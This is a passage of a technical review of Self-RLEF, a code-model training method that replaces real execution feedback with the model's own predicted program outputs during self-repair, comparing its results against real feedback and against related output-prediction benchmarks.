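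*The Imitation Game* (2026) instead keeps traces short by having a model insert a few print statements into an accepted contest solution, without changing any of the original code. The prose is then based on the printed values. This avoids throwing out long-running programs, but the model that writes the prose has less information about what happens between one printed value and the next.

### Reinforcement learning on output prediction

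Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate explanations that another model wrote. In the next stage, it writes its own explanations, and the reward depends only on its final prediction. The model reads a program and its text input, reasons about the run for as long as its context allows, and predicts the text the program would print. It earns the +1 reward only if the prediction matches the real output, with a tolerance of 0.00001 for decimal numbers.

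The examples come from about 12,200 CodeContests training problems. CWM and Qwen2.5-7B each wrote ten solutions per problem, and Maimon and colleagues kept up to four correct ones from each model. Pairing every solution with each of the problem's public tests gave about 143,000 examples. They limited the number of solutions because all correct programs for a problem produce the same output. (This is not quite true of contest problems in general. By the estimate of Li and colleagues, about a quarter of the CodeContests validation problems accept more than one answer.)

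Because this stage of training keeps only correct programs, a model can earn the reward without tracing the code. It can infer what problem the program solves and then solve that problem for the given input, since a correct program's real output is the same as its intended output. For example, a correct largest-number program prints `-1` for `-4 -1`, and either method gives that answer. The two methods differ only on faulty programs. The faulty version that starts from 0 prints `0`, but a model that guesses the program's purpose will predict `-1` and miss the kind of bug the repair loop is meant to catch.

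Other work suggests that the risk is real. Lee and Huang, in *SolidCoder*, describe models that imagine correct behavior for faulty code and then confidently approve it. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* checks whether predicted intermediate values are consistent with each other, to find output predictions that are right only because of a shortcut or leaked data. The fine-tuning stage gives some protection, since its explanations follow real traces even where the code is wrong. Maimon and colleagues follow the tracing procedure of *CWM*, which used a balanced mix of correct and incorrect contest solutions. They also kept incorrect programs in the sets used to measure prediction accuracy, so a model that always guessed the intended output would lose points.

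The model trains on output prediction and problem solving in the same run. Output prediction makes up 15% of the samples in single-response training and 25% in repair-loop training, and its reward has a weight of 0.8. The CWM model trained for 10,000 updates on 192 H100 processors. Maimon and colleagues stopped the Qwen models at 4,000 updates, because longer training led to endless repetition and collapse, and selected the best checkpoint by its score on the CodeContests validation problems. Those problems are also in the DMC evaluation set, so the Qwen models' DMC scores may be slightly too high.

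### The loop

The *CWM* report contains an early, untrained version of the idea. In one of its transcripts, the model wrote a contest program, made up some tests, predicted what the program would print on each, and only then ran the code to compare. Self-RLEF leaves out the run and turns the rest into a fixed procedure:

```
program = model(SOLVE, problem)

repeat up to 9 times:
    reports = empty list
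    for each public test (input, expected):
        predicted = model(SIMULATE, program, input)
        add (input, expected, predicted) to reports

    answer = model(SUBMIT OR FIX, problem, program, reports)
    if answer is "submit":
        return program
    program = answer

return program
```

One model does all three jobs, with a different prompt for each. The last line returns the newest program if the model never submits. The published algorithm has no such line, but this is the natural reading of it.

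| Step | In the prompt | Not in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | Problem statement with its public tests | – | A program |
| Simulate | The program and one test input | Problem statement, expected output, reasoning from other steps | The predicted output |
| Submit or fix | Problem statement, current program, and the input, expected output and predicted output of each public test | Earlier programs, reasoning from other steps | A "submit" marker or a new program |

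In RLEF, the system compared the outputs and ended the dialogue as soon as a program passed every public test. In Self-RLEF, the model decides when to stop. It can submit a program despite a predicted failure if it judges the prediction to be wrong, and it can revise a program whose predicted outputs all match if it finds another problem. This gives the loop a second chance to catch simulation errors, but the model may also misjudge accurate reports.

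The number of responses in the loop can far exceed the turn limit. Maimon and colleagues allow ten programs at inference, the first attempt and nine repairs. On a problem with two public tests, a rollout that uses all ten also includes at least 18 simulations, each with its own chain of reasoning. The model usually submits earlier, after 3.33 turns on average.

### Why every step gets a fresh prompt

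RLEF adds each program and its results to one growing dialogue. Maimon and colleagues instead start a new prompt for every step and copy in only what that step needs, which they call context switching.

The simulator must not see the expected output, because it could copy that output instead of simulating the program. The training programs are all correct, so copying would earn +1 every time and the simulator would not learn to simulate execution. At inference, a simulator that had learned to copy would predict that every program passes, and the loop would submit every first attempt.

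The reasoning behind the program could mislead the simulator in a similar way. Suppose the model wrote, while solving the largest-number problem, that its program "handles negative numbers correctly". If the simulator read this before tracing the run on `-4 -1`, it might predict the output `-1` without checking. Given only the code, it has to trace the run with `best` starting at 0. The separation isn't complete, though, because variable names and comments still hint at what the code should do, and the same weights that produced the mistake are used to look for it.

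Fresh prompts also keep the context short. A reasoning model can generate tens of thousands of tokens per response, so a single dialogue with ten programs and all their simulations would soon exceed CWM's context limit of 131,072 tokens.

This design also allows nine repairs at inference after training with only one. Each repair prompt contains just a problem, a program and a list of reports, so the ninth has the same form as the first. In RLEF's dialogue, a ninth repair would follow eight earlier ones, a longer history than any in training. The disadvantage is that the prompt omits earlier failed attempts, so the model can return to a program it has already rejected or try the same wrong fix twice.

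### Where real execution remains

The method removes the interpreter from the use of the model but not from its training.

| Purpose | Source of the program's output |
|---|---|
| Traces for fine-tuning | Real execution |
| Correct answers for output prediction | Real execution |
| Feedback between attempts during repair training | Real execution |
| Reward for the final program | Real execution |
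| Feedback between attempts at inference | The model's prediction |
| Scoring in the evaluation | Real execution |

In a repair rollout during training, the model writes a program, reads the real outputs on the public tests, and either submits or writes one more program. The model practices the simulation step only in the separate output-prediction task, not in these rollouts, and it first combines the two skills at inference.

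Maimon and colleagues used real feedback during training because the model predicts outputs poorly at the start of reinforcement learning. If predicted feedback were often wrong early on, the model might learn to ignore it and keep ignoring it after it became reliable. They considered switching from real to predicted outputs partway through training, but preliminary runs showed no noticeable difference from switching only at inference, so they switched only at inference, which was simpler. They give no figures for this comparison.

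One would expect a gap, because the two kinds of feedback require different behavior. During training, a mismatch between the expected and the reported output always means that the program did not print the expected output. At inference, the program may be correct and the simulation wrong. A model trained only on real feedback has no practice in telling these cases apart. Perhaps the predictions were accurate enough by the end of training that this rarely mattered, or perhaps the preliminary runs were too small to detect a difference.

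Anyone rebuilding the method would still need a sandbox, the test suites and enough machines to run a very large number of programs. They would also have to decide how to divide the reward for the final program between the separate prompts of a rollout, which the paper doesn't specify. In the algorithm that Maimon and colleagues take from *CWM*, all tokens that the model wrote in a rollout share the same advantage, and applying this across the prompts would be the obvious choice.

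### A worked example: Backspace

Maimon and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Codeforces problem Backspace. The input is two strings, s and t. Someone types s letter by letter, but may press Backspace in place of any letter. Backspace deletes the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program must print YES if the screen can show t at the end, and NO otherwise.

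The model's first program keeps a set of all texts that could be on the screen and updates it for each letter of s. Condensed and with new variable names, the central part is:

```
screens = {""}
for letter in s:
    updated = set()
    for text in screens:
        updated.add(text + letter)      # type the letter
        if len(text) > 0:
            updated.add(text[:-1])      # press Backspace
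    screens = updated
print("YES" if t in screens else "NO")
```

The mistake is the condition `len(text) > 0`, which prevents the program from pressing Backspace on an empty screen, even though the problem allows it. Deleting the condition fixes the program, because in Python removing the last letter of an empty string gives an empty string.

The first case in the public test has s = "ababa" and t = "ba". The table lists the possible screens after each letter, with `""` for the empty screen.

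| After | With the mistake | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| start | `""` | `""` |
| a | a | `""`, a |
| b | `""`, ab | `""`, b, ab |
| a | a, aba | `""`, a, ba, aba |
| b | `""`, ab, abab | `""`, b, ab, bab, abab |
| a | a, aba, ababa | `""`, a, ba, aba, baba, ababa |

The faulty program prints NO because the last row of the middle column doesn't contain "ba", while the corrected program prints YES because the last column does contain it. One way to produce "ba" is to press Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters.

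The faulty program cannot find this answer because, under its rule, every key press makes the text exactly one letter longer or shorter. After five presses the length must be odd, but "ba" has two letters. The same argument applies to the fourth case in the public test, where s has six letters and t has five. The correct answer to the other two cases is NO, so the faulty program prints NO four times, while the expected output is YES, NO, NO, YES.

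Maimon and colleagues print an abbreviated transcript. In the simulation step, the model traces the faulty program and correctly predicts that it outputs NO throughout. The next prompt shows this prediction alongside the expected output. The model identifies the mismatch, rereads the code, finds that Backspace on an empty screen should leave it empty, and removes the condition. A second simulation predicts YES, NO, NO, YES. The model then judges the program correct and submits it.

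### What a predicted output leaves out

The loop passes on the simulator's predicted output but not its reasoning, which can contain useful information. While tracing the faulty program, the model wrote that it could not press Backspace because the text was empty. This was a direct clue to the bug, but the next prompt left it out, so the model had to find the bug again by reading the code. Maimon and colleagues would like to pass on the full explanation, which could also reveal a program that passes a test by luck, but their first attempts made training unstable. They suspect this is partly because an explanation has no clear reward, unlike an output, which is either right or wrong.

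A larger omission is how much time and memory a program uses. RLEF's feedback also reports crashes, timeouts and exceeded memory limits. A predicted output can show a wrong answer and perhaps a crash, but not whether the program stayed within its time and memory limits. A program must do so to count as correct. *CWM*, for instance, gives a positive reward only if a solution passes all tests within the specified time and memory.

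Even a perfect output simulator would miss a timeout like the one in the largest-remainder transcript from Gehring and colleagues. The simulator would have predicted the right answers for the slow second program, and the loop would probably have submitted it. Such programs may also become more common with training, since Gehring and colleagues found that after RLEF, the models' first attempts gave fewer wrong outputs but exceeded the time limit more often.

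Little in the simulator's training would help it detect slow code. The output-prediction examples contain only programs that passed their tests, and the fine-tuning data excludes traces of more than 10,000 events. The prompt for the submit-or-fix step includes the problem statement and its limits on input size, so the model could still notice a slow method there.

It did not do so for Backspace. The repaired program gives the right answers, but the set of possible screens can grow very fast. If all the letters of s are different, the set has 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 members after the first five letters, each number the sum of the previous two. It has 317,811 members after the whole alphabet, and more than 86 billion after the alphabet is typed twice. The problem allows strings of up to 100,000 letters, with a limit of 2 seconds and 256 megabytes. The program cannot meet those limits on long, varied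 strings, although Maimon and colleagues present it as a successful solution.

Running the public test would not have exposed this either, because its longest string has six letters. But with an interpreter, a programmer could try a string of 50 letters and see within seconds that the program doesn't finish. CodeContests also counts many slow programs as correct. Its tests lack the largest inputs because Codeforces, according to Li and colleagues, does not display tests longer than about 400 characters in full. CodeContests scores therefore understate how much a repair loop loses when it cannot measure running time.

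## Side-by-side comparisons of simulated and real feedback

Maimon and colleagues ran their trained CWM model through the repair loop twice, once with its own predicted outputs as feedback and once with real ones. The weights, the prompts and the limit of ten programs stayed the same, so the difference between the two scores is the simulation gap. This appears to be the only published experiment that compares predicted and real feedback in a loop where the model was trained for repair. *MLE-World* (2026) is similar in that it uses predicted terminal output to select and revise machine-learning experiments, but it switches to real execution when its confidence is low.

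### The swap in the trained loop

The baseline is a CWM model that Maimon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to solve each problem in a single response. The table gives solve rates in percent and includes the original CWM release for reference.

| | DMC pass@1 | DMC pass@5 | DMC pass@10 | LCB-IO pass@1 | LCB-IO pass@5 | LCB-IO pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official CWM, one response | 49.0 | 63.7 | 67.9 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
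| Single-turn training, one response | 60.8 | 72.8 | 76.0 | 61.0 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| Repair loop, simulated feedback | 63.2 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 71.9 |
| Repair loop, real feedback | 65.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 | 63.8 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Share of the gain recovered | 53% | 83% | 91% | 46% | 73% | 75% |

The last row is not in the paper. It divides the gain from the simulated loop by the gain from the real one, both measured from the single-turn model. For pass@1 on DMC, the CodeContests problems, this is

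$$\frac{63.2 - 60.8}{65.3 - 60.8} = \frac{2.4}{4.5} \approx 53\%$$

At pass@1, simulated feedback recovers about half of what real feedback adds, and at pass@10 it recovers most of it. Pass@1 is the more informative column because a problem counts at pass@10 if any of ten rollouts solves it, so a wrong prediction in one rollout has little effect. When Gehring and colleagues gave their models feedback from unrelated problems, pass@1 fell but pass@10 dropped only slightly, because the models still wrote a series of different programs and one of them was often right. Nearly useless feedback might therefore recover much of the pass@10 gain too, so recovering 91% of that gain doesn't mean the predictions are 91% as useful as real results.

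Maimon and colleagues did not run a random-feedback control of this kind, so it's unclear how much of even the 2.4 points comes from the content of the predictions and how much from asking the model to look at its program again.

The comparison with the baseline is also uneven in compute, because the single-turn model writes one program while the loop averages 3.33 turns and also has to simulate the tests. A fairer baseline would let the single-turn model use as many tokens as the loop to write several programs and then choose one. The comparison between simulated and real feedback is less uneven, though the simulated version still has to generate its predictions.

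With a limit of three programs instead of ten, the model used 2.38 turns on average. Pass@1 on DMC was 61.5% with simulated feedback and 62.7% with real feedback. On LCB-IO, the LiveCodeBench problems, it was 61.5% and 63.3%. The simulated loop beat the single-turn model by only 0.7 points on DMC and 0.5 points on LCB-IO, or 37% and 22% of the real loop's gain. Most of the benefit from simulated feedback thus came from allowing more than three programs, although training had allowed only two. The turn limit may not explain the whole difference, because the sampling temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, also differed (0.6 with three programs and 1.0 with ten).

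### Repairs, breakages and a weaker first attempt

Maimon and colleagues also compared the first program of each rollout with the one the model finally submitted. These are the results for simulated feedback on DMC, in percent of rollouts:

| First program → submitted program | Public tests | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails → fails | 16.3 | 31.8 |
| Fails → passes (repaired) | 17.0 | 10.4 |
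| Passes → fails (broken) | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Passes → passes | 65.5 | 52.8 |

On the private tests, 57.8% of first programs were correct. The loop repaired 10.4% of all programs and broke 5.0%, which raised the share of correct programs to 63.2%. It fixed about one in four wrong programs and broke about one in twelve correct ones. The breakages cancelled almost half of the repairs, so Maimon and colleagues' conclusion that the model rarely degrades correct solutions is a fair description of the public tests but not of the private ones.

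The first programs are also 3 points worse than those of the single-turn model, which solves 60.8%. The loop adds 5.4 points to its first attempts, but 3.0 of those only make up for the weaker start, so the reported gain over the single-turn model is 2.4 points.

For deciding whether to adopt the whole method, the relevant baseline is the single-turn model, and simulated feedback gains 2.4 points over it. The first attempt is a better baseline for judging the feedback alone, because the same weights and prompt produce it in both versions of the loop. Measured from there, real feedback adds about 7.5 points and simulated feedback 5.4, so the simulated loop keeps about 72% of the gain, compared with 53% when measured from the single-turn model. Maimon and colleagues don't give the first-attempt score for LCB-IO, so the same calculation isn't possible there.

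One possible cause of the weaker start is that a quarter of the repair run's training samples went to output prediction. Another is that the reward depends on the last program, so training puts less pressure on a model that can revise to get the first one right. Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether repair training weakens first attempts. On independent attempts, the 70B RLEF model of Gehring and colleagues beat its single-turn counterpart on the test problems but scored lower on the validation problems (25.8% versus 28.3%). *Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), found a slight advantage for single-turn training when each model wrote 128 kernels independently.

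#### Why public passes rise faster than private ones

The share of programs that pass the public tests rises by 15.8 points over the loop, from 66.7% to 82.5%, but the share that is correct rises by only 5.4 points. If every correct program also passes the public tests, wrong programs that pass them make up 8.9% of first programs and 19.3% of submitted ones. Many repairs must therefore pass the public tests without being correct, like the careless one in the largest-number problem, which starts from -1000.

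With real feedback, 86.1% of submitted programs pass the public tests and 65.3% are correct, so 20.8% pass the public tests but are wrong. Better simulation would not solve this, because the small number of public tests limits self-repair with either real or simulated feedback.

The breakages show a different weakness. Under the same assumption, programs that ended up failing a public test account for at most 1.2 of the 5.0 points. The other 3.8 or more were correct programs that the model replaced with wrong ones that still passed the public tests. The simulator may have wrongly predicted a failure, leading the model to "fix" correct code, or the predictions may have been right and the model changed the program for some other reason. The same breakdown for the loop with real feedback would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include it.

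Real execution would allow RLEF's rule of stopping as soon as a program passes every public test, so a correct first program would be submitted unchanged. The rule would also prevent some repairs by stopping on wrong programs that happen to pass the public tests, so its net effect is unclear. Maimon and colleagues don't report a version with this stricter rule.

### Are the differences larger than the noise?

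A 2.4-point difference on DMC is about seven of its 282 problems, and the 1.3-point gain on LCB-IO is about four of 287. Maimon and colleagues give no error bars for any of these solve rates.

A rough estimate is possible with a rule of thumb from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, who compared very large numbers of model pairs on the same questions. For a typical pair, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is close to

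$$\text{SE}(A - B) \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the accuracy of one model and N the number of questions. With p = 0.63 and N = 282, this is 2.9 points. A difference would have to reach 5.6 points, or 1.96 standard errors, to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the pass@1 differences between the trained models reaches that. The largest, between single-turn training and the loop with real feedback on DMC, is 4.5 points.

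This is too pessimistic because the formula assumes one answer per question. Estimating pass@10 takes at least ten rollouts per problem, so the pass@1 scores should be averages over many answers, which vary less by chance. For HumanEval's 164 questions, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the smallest detectable difference from 8 points to between 2 and 4. If averaging helps as much here, the smallest detectable difference for 282 problems is roughly 1.5 to 3 points. The DMC differences of 2.4 (simulated feedback over single-turn training) and 2.1 (real over simulated) fall inside this range, and the LCB-IO differences of 1.3 and 1.5 are at its lower end or just below.

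The difference between real and simulated feedback is probably more reliable than the difference from the single-turn model. Both feedback conditions use the same weights on the same problems, so their results should be highly correlated. The difference from the single-turn model also depends on how two separate training runs happened to turn out, and more samples per problem would not reduce that uncertainty.

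The paper contains some hints about the size of the noise. It reports the public-test pass rate of the single-turn CWM model twice, as 74.7% and 73.4% on DMC and as 82.9% and 81.7% on LCB-IO. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but if the model is the same in both places, a rerun can move a score by more than a percentage point. In the three-program setting, simulated feedback also scored higher than real feedback at pass@10 on DMC, 79.6% to 78.8%, which is hard to explain except as chance.

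In all six columns of the ten-turn results, single-turn training scores lowest, simulated feedback scores higher, and real feedback scores highest. The columns overlap heavily, so they aren't six independent confirmations, but the loop probably helps and real feedback probably helps more. The exact shares are much less certain, because each divides one small difference by another.

### The same loop without the training

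To test whether the loop helps by itself, Maimon and colleagues ran it with two models they had not trained for it, Qwen3-32B and the official CWM. Pass@1 fell on both benchmarks.

| | DMC, one response | DMC, loop | LCB-IO, one response | LCB-IO, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.7 | 34.1 | 58.6 | 38.5 |
| Official CWM | 49.0 | 44.2 | 57.4 | 50.0 |

Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 and 20.1 points, and CWM lost 4.8 and 7.4. Pass@10 changed little, with Qwen3-32B losing 1.4 and 0.1 points and CWM gaining 0.9 and 0.2. The models could still solve nearly the same set of problems, but much less consistently.

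Maimon and colleagues read examples and found that the models struggled to predict outputs and ignored the feedback. Ignoring the feedback can't fully explain Qwen3-32B's 20-point loss, because a model that always submitted its first program would score the same as without the loop. Qwen3-32B must also have replaced many correct programs with wrong ones or failed in some other way, such as not following the required answer format. Maimon and colleagues did not give these models real feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether the predictions or the repairs mainly caused the loss.

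In an earlier study of prompted models, *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested both versions. They asked models to explain and revise their own programs after seeing a few worked examples. In one variant, the model traced the program's execution line by line in its own words. They tested this variant with real test results, and again with no execution, so that the model had to judge correctness for itself. The scores below are accuracies in percent. TransCoder tests translation from C++ to Python.

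| | No debugging | Own trace, no execution | Own trace and real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 78.4 | 89.5 |

On MBPP, debugging without execution recovered between 31% and 51% of the gain from debugging with execution, not far from the pass@1 shares reported by Maimon and colleagues. On TransCoder, Codex recovered 47%, GPT-4 9% and GPT-3.5 nothing. The TransCoder comparison favors real results because the prompt includes all ten unit tests and debugging applies only to programs that fail one. The system can therefore use real results to decide when to stop, which prevents further changes to programs that already pass.

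These older models mostly avoided the losses seen with Qwen3-32B. One reason may be that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were overconfident in their first programs when they had no execution results. A model that almost always approves its own code rarely changes it, so it has few chances to break a correct program or fix a wrong one.

Simulation caused a larger loss in Lee and Huang's SolidCoder, a more recent system built on GPT-4o. The model invents test inputs and states properties that a correct output must have, for example that a sorted list is as long as the original. SolidCoder then runs the program to check those properties. When the model traced the program in text instead, accuracy on 165 CodeContests problems fell from 77.0% to 69.1%, a difference of 13 problems. By the rule of thumb above, this is a little more than two standard errors.

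That 7.9-point loss is nearly four times the 2.1-point gap that Maimon and colleagues reported on DMC. Training may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o had no special training in tracing its own code. The tasks also differ, because in SolidCoder the model writes the tests and has to think of the right input before tracing can expose a bug. The two results are still consistent with simulation causing a smaller loss once a model has been trained for it.

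### Selecting among programs instead of repairing one

Maimon and colleagues also used predicted test results to choose among finished programs, with their best@k rule. This improved accuracy by 2 to 8 points over submitting a single program. It also did better than submitting the program with the shortest reasoning, a selection rule that takes little compute and needs no tests.

Models evidently don't reliably check their programs against the public tests while writing them, even though the tests are in the problem statement. Only 56.3% of the programs that Qwen3-32B wrote for DMC passed all the public tests, but for 79.0% of the problems at least one of ten programs did. Even for the single-turn CWM model, the figures were 73.4% and 87.6%. A selector can therefore raise the pass rate by choosing among the ten programs, without writing any new code.

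Maimon and colleagues also trained and tested a model with the public tests removed from the problem statement. Its accuracy dropped notably, but using those tests to select programs recovered much of the loss. The researchers suggest that tests may be more valuable for checking a program if the model hasn't already used them to write it.

For CWM, selection with simulated tests came close to selection with executed tests. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-7B when one model did both the solving and the predicting, but it shrank when Maimon and colleagues trained a separate copy for each job. This suggests that part of the gap arises because the smaller model doesn't have enough capacity to learn both skills well.

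A specialized simulator can also check programs from other models. Maimon and colleagues used a CWM model trained only on output prediction to select among programs generated by Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B and the single-turn CWM model. In each case, the results were only slightly worse than with real execution. Selecting among another model's programs is the easiest part of the method to reuse, because the other model only has to generate them.

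#### Why ten samples beat ten turns

Using simulated tests to select one of ten independent programs (best@10) scored higher than pass@1 for the repair loop with up to ten turns. Maimon and colleagues suspect that the loop explores too little, because the model keeps patching its first idea when it should try a different one and often submits long before the turn limit. Ten independent programs are more varied. On DMC, the single-turn model solves 60.8% of problems with one program, and at least one of ten programs is correct for 76.0%. Selection can therefore add at most about 15 points to the score of a single attempt, while the loop improved on its own first attempts by 5.4 points.

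Selection also can't break a correct program. If a simulated test result wrongly marks the program as failing, it stays in the pool and may still be selected, whereas the repair loop may overwrite it.

The comparison is uneven because best@10 always generates ten full programs, while the loop usually stops much sooner. Maimon and colleagues point out that the loop may therefore be the better choice when compute is limited, but they don't compare the two with equal compute.

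*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares independent samples with successive revisions on LiveCodeBench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller DeepSeek-R1 models. Choosing the best of several independent programs was consistently better than revising. Gemini's revisions improved with more samples when each depended only on the latest program, but performance stayed flat when the prompt kept the whole history. This gives some support to the use of fresh prompts in Self-RLEF.

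However, repair sometimes beats independent sampling at the same number of programs. It did so after RLEF training, with a limit of five turns. *Kevin* found the same for CUDA kernels, where 16 attempts of eight turns each were usually better than 128 single-turn attempts, even for the untrained model. This is probably because kernels are also judged by their speed, which a programmer can improve in small steps, whereas a contest program that uses the wrong algorithm usually needs a new start.

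### When nobody supplies the expected output

In all of Maimon and colleagues' experiments, the public tests come with correct expected outputs. Without such tests, the model also has to supply the expected outputs, which can reduce accuracy. Lee and Huang report that when CodeSIM, an earlier system that relies on simulated execution, was given model-written tests by its developers, accuracy fell by 9.3 points, even though the developers kept only tests that appeared in two separate generations. For this reason, SolidCoder checks properties instead of exact outputs.

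Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DuET*, measured what happens when a system selects programs using expected outputs of its own. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 20 programs for each of 554 easy LiveCodeBench problems, and five generated inputs served as tests. They compared several ways of obtaining the expected outputs:

| Source of the expected outputs | Accuracy of the selected program |
|---|---|
| No tests, no selection | 33.9% |
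| Predicted directly from the problem statement | 54.2% |
| Real execution of the candidate programs | 48.6% |
| Simulated execution of pseudocode | 55.9% |
| Real execution and simulation, by vote | 57.4% |

Here simulation outperforms real execution by 7.3 points. The interpreter runs each candidate correctly, but the candidates themselves may be wrong, and their wrong outputs are then used as the expected outputs for ranking those same candidates. If most of the programs for the largest-number problem start their running maximum at 0, the expected output for `-4 -1` becomes `0`, and the candidates with this bug rank higher. Pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, leaves out many of the details where such bugs occur, so a simulation of it is less likely to repeat them.

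## Measurements of how well models predict execution

A repair loop can fail because the model predicts the wrong output or because it revises the program badly. Output-prediction benchmarks test only the predictions.

### Short functions

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) built *CRUXEval*, the standard test of this kind. They prompted Code Llama 34B to write Python functions and inputs to run them on, with each function based on one of 69 built-in methods for strings, lists and dictionaries. They kept only functions that a good programmer could work out in about a minute without notes, which ruled out decimal arithmetic and long calculations. They then drew 800 of these at random, each 3 to 13 lines long.

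GPT-4 correctly predicted 63% of function outputs when it answered directly and about 82% when it reasoned step by step. On 54 functions it failed in all ten attempts, even with reasoning. One function returns "Half Life" for any number between 0 and 1000 except 6174. GPT-4 consistently predicted "Half Life" for 6173 because its reasoning treated 6173 as less than 1000.

Frontier models have since come close to 100% on the benchmark. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99.1% accuracy for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. On ten new inputs for each of 684 functions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6%. GPT-5.2 also fell to about 76% when they kept the original inputs and rewrote the code without changing what it does. These drops may have occurred because GPT-5.2 had seen the published benchmark in training.

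Some of the new inputs made a function crash, and the models predicted these results less accurately. Gemini 3 Pro named the right kind of error in 49% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 15%. The instructions were to give an output value, which may have encouraged the models to make one up. Predicting crashes matters for self-repair because a program can fail a test by crashing.

### Faulty programs

Code Llama wrote the CRUXEval functions without a stated problem to solve, so they have no bugs in the usual sense. A repair loop is useful only for programs that don't do what their author intended. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on such programs. It collected wrong solutions from several open code models and kept those that looked plausible, which for HumanEval meant passing at least 10% of an extended set of tests. It then asked models to predict the output from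 the code alone, without the problem statement.

When a wrong program still gave the right output for an input, the models predicted that output about as well as they did for correct programs. They did much worse on inputs that exposed the bug, often predicting what a correct program would output, in some cases more often than the real output. GPT-4 made this mistake less often than the other models, but it still made it. In one example, a function meant to check whether brackets match starts by returning False if the text contains a closing bracket, so it returns False for `()`. GPT-4 traced the code to that line but decided that the condition did not apply because the closing bracket came after the opening one.

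The models were no worse at predicting the execution of their own faulty programs than those of other models. In these experiments, they therefore seem to have judged what code does by its apparent purpose, whoever wrote it. Self-RLEF also hides the problem statement during simulation, but hiding it was not enough to prevent this error in these older models.

### Contest programs after training

Maimon and colleagues found that training on their prose traces greatly improved prediction on short functions. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.5% on CRUXEval when fine-tuned with the traces and 48.5% when fine-tuned without them. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 68.0% with the traces and 37.5% without them.

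On contest programs, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. For LiveCodeBench solutions written by CWM and Qwen2.5-7B, CWM correctly predicted 30.3% of outputs before reinforcement learning and 89.6% after reinforcement learning on prediction alone. The traces still helped a little after this stage, as Qwen2.5-7B reached 79.7% with them and 75.7% without them.

In the next table, models predict the outputs of their own solutions, which is the harder case for a repair loop. "Joint" training combines output prediction with solving problems. The "any of five" columns give the share of runs for which at least one of five predictions was right. All figures are percentages.

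| Model and training | DMC, one attempt | DMC, any of five | LCB-IO, one attempt | LCB-IO, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official CWM | 57.7 | 80.4 | 68.6 | 87.9 |
| CWM, joint | 80.2 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 91.0 |
| CWM, prediction only | 85.0 | 89.8 | 88.6 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, joint | 68.4 | 83.1 | 76.5 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prediction only | 74.6 | 86.8 | 80.1 | 89.2 |

CWM scores 4.8 points lower on DMC and 2.1 points lower on LCB-IO after joint training than after training on prediction alone. Part of the reason is probably that it gets less training on prediction, since only 15% of the samples in the joint run are output predictions. The two tasks also compete for the same weights, which would explain why the smaller Qwen2.5-7B loses more (6.2 and 3.6 points). Maimon and colleagues don't report a joint run with as much prediction training as the prediction-only run, which would help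 to separate the two causes.

Many of the remaining errors recur on every attempt. On DMC, the joint CWM model is wrong in 19.8% of single attempts and wrong all five times on 12.8% of runs, which would almost never happen if its errors were independent from one attempt to the next. About two thirds of its errors therefore fall on runs that it gets wrong every time, and repeating the simulation and taking the most common answer cannot correct them. Training mainly removed errors that a retry could have fixed, which fell from 22.7 percentage points in the official model to 7.0 in the joint model. The persistent errors fell from 19.6 to 12.8.

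#### Can the trained model see its own bugs?

Maimon and colleagues conclude that, contrary to *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, models can reliably simulate their own code. The average accuracy is weak evidence for this, because most of the programs pass every public test (about 73% of the single-turn CWM model's programs on DMC and about 82% on LCB-IO). A predictor that always gave the intended output would be right on all of those runs, so it could score above 70% on DMC without detecting any bugs. The joint model's scores are only 5 to 7 points above these pass rates.

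The selection experiments are better evidence. If the simulator predicted a pass for every program, best@k would be a random choice and gain nothing. For CWM, best@k with simulated results nearly matched selection with real tests, so the trained model must recognize many failing programs. The paper doesn't show how many, because it gives only the average accuracy and not separate figures for passing and failing runs.

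### Long runs and intermediate values

Public tests are usually small, so they provide little evidence of how well models predict longer runs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) presents a benchmark of 400 cases drawn from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these cases, 318 come from LiveCodeBench's hard problems, 22 from CodeContests and 30 from textbook algorithms. The other 30 all use the same routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks, with different inputs. The models cannot run code or use tools.

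Each case has four tasks:

- predict the final output on an input that gives a short run
- predict the final output of the same program on an input that gives a longer run
- predict the values of selected variables at a given point inside a loop during the longer run
- predict the values of the same variables just after that loop ends.

In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and adds to a running total at each character. The right answer is 9 for the short input, which has 5 characters, and 251,502 for the long input, which has 1,002. In the other two tasks, the model must predict the total and two counters after 501 passes through the loop and after all 1,002.

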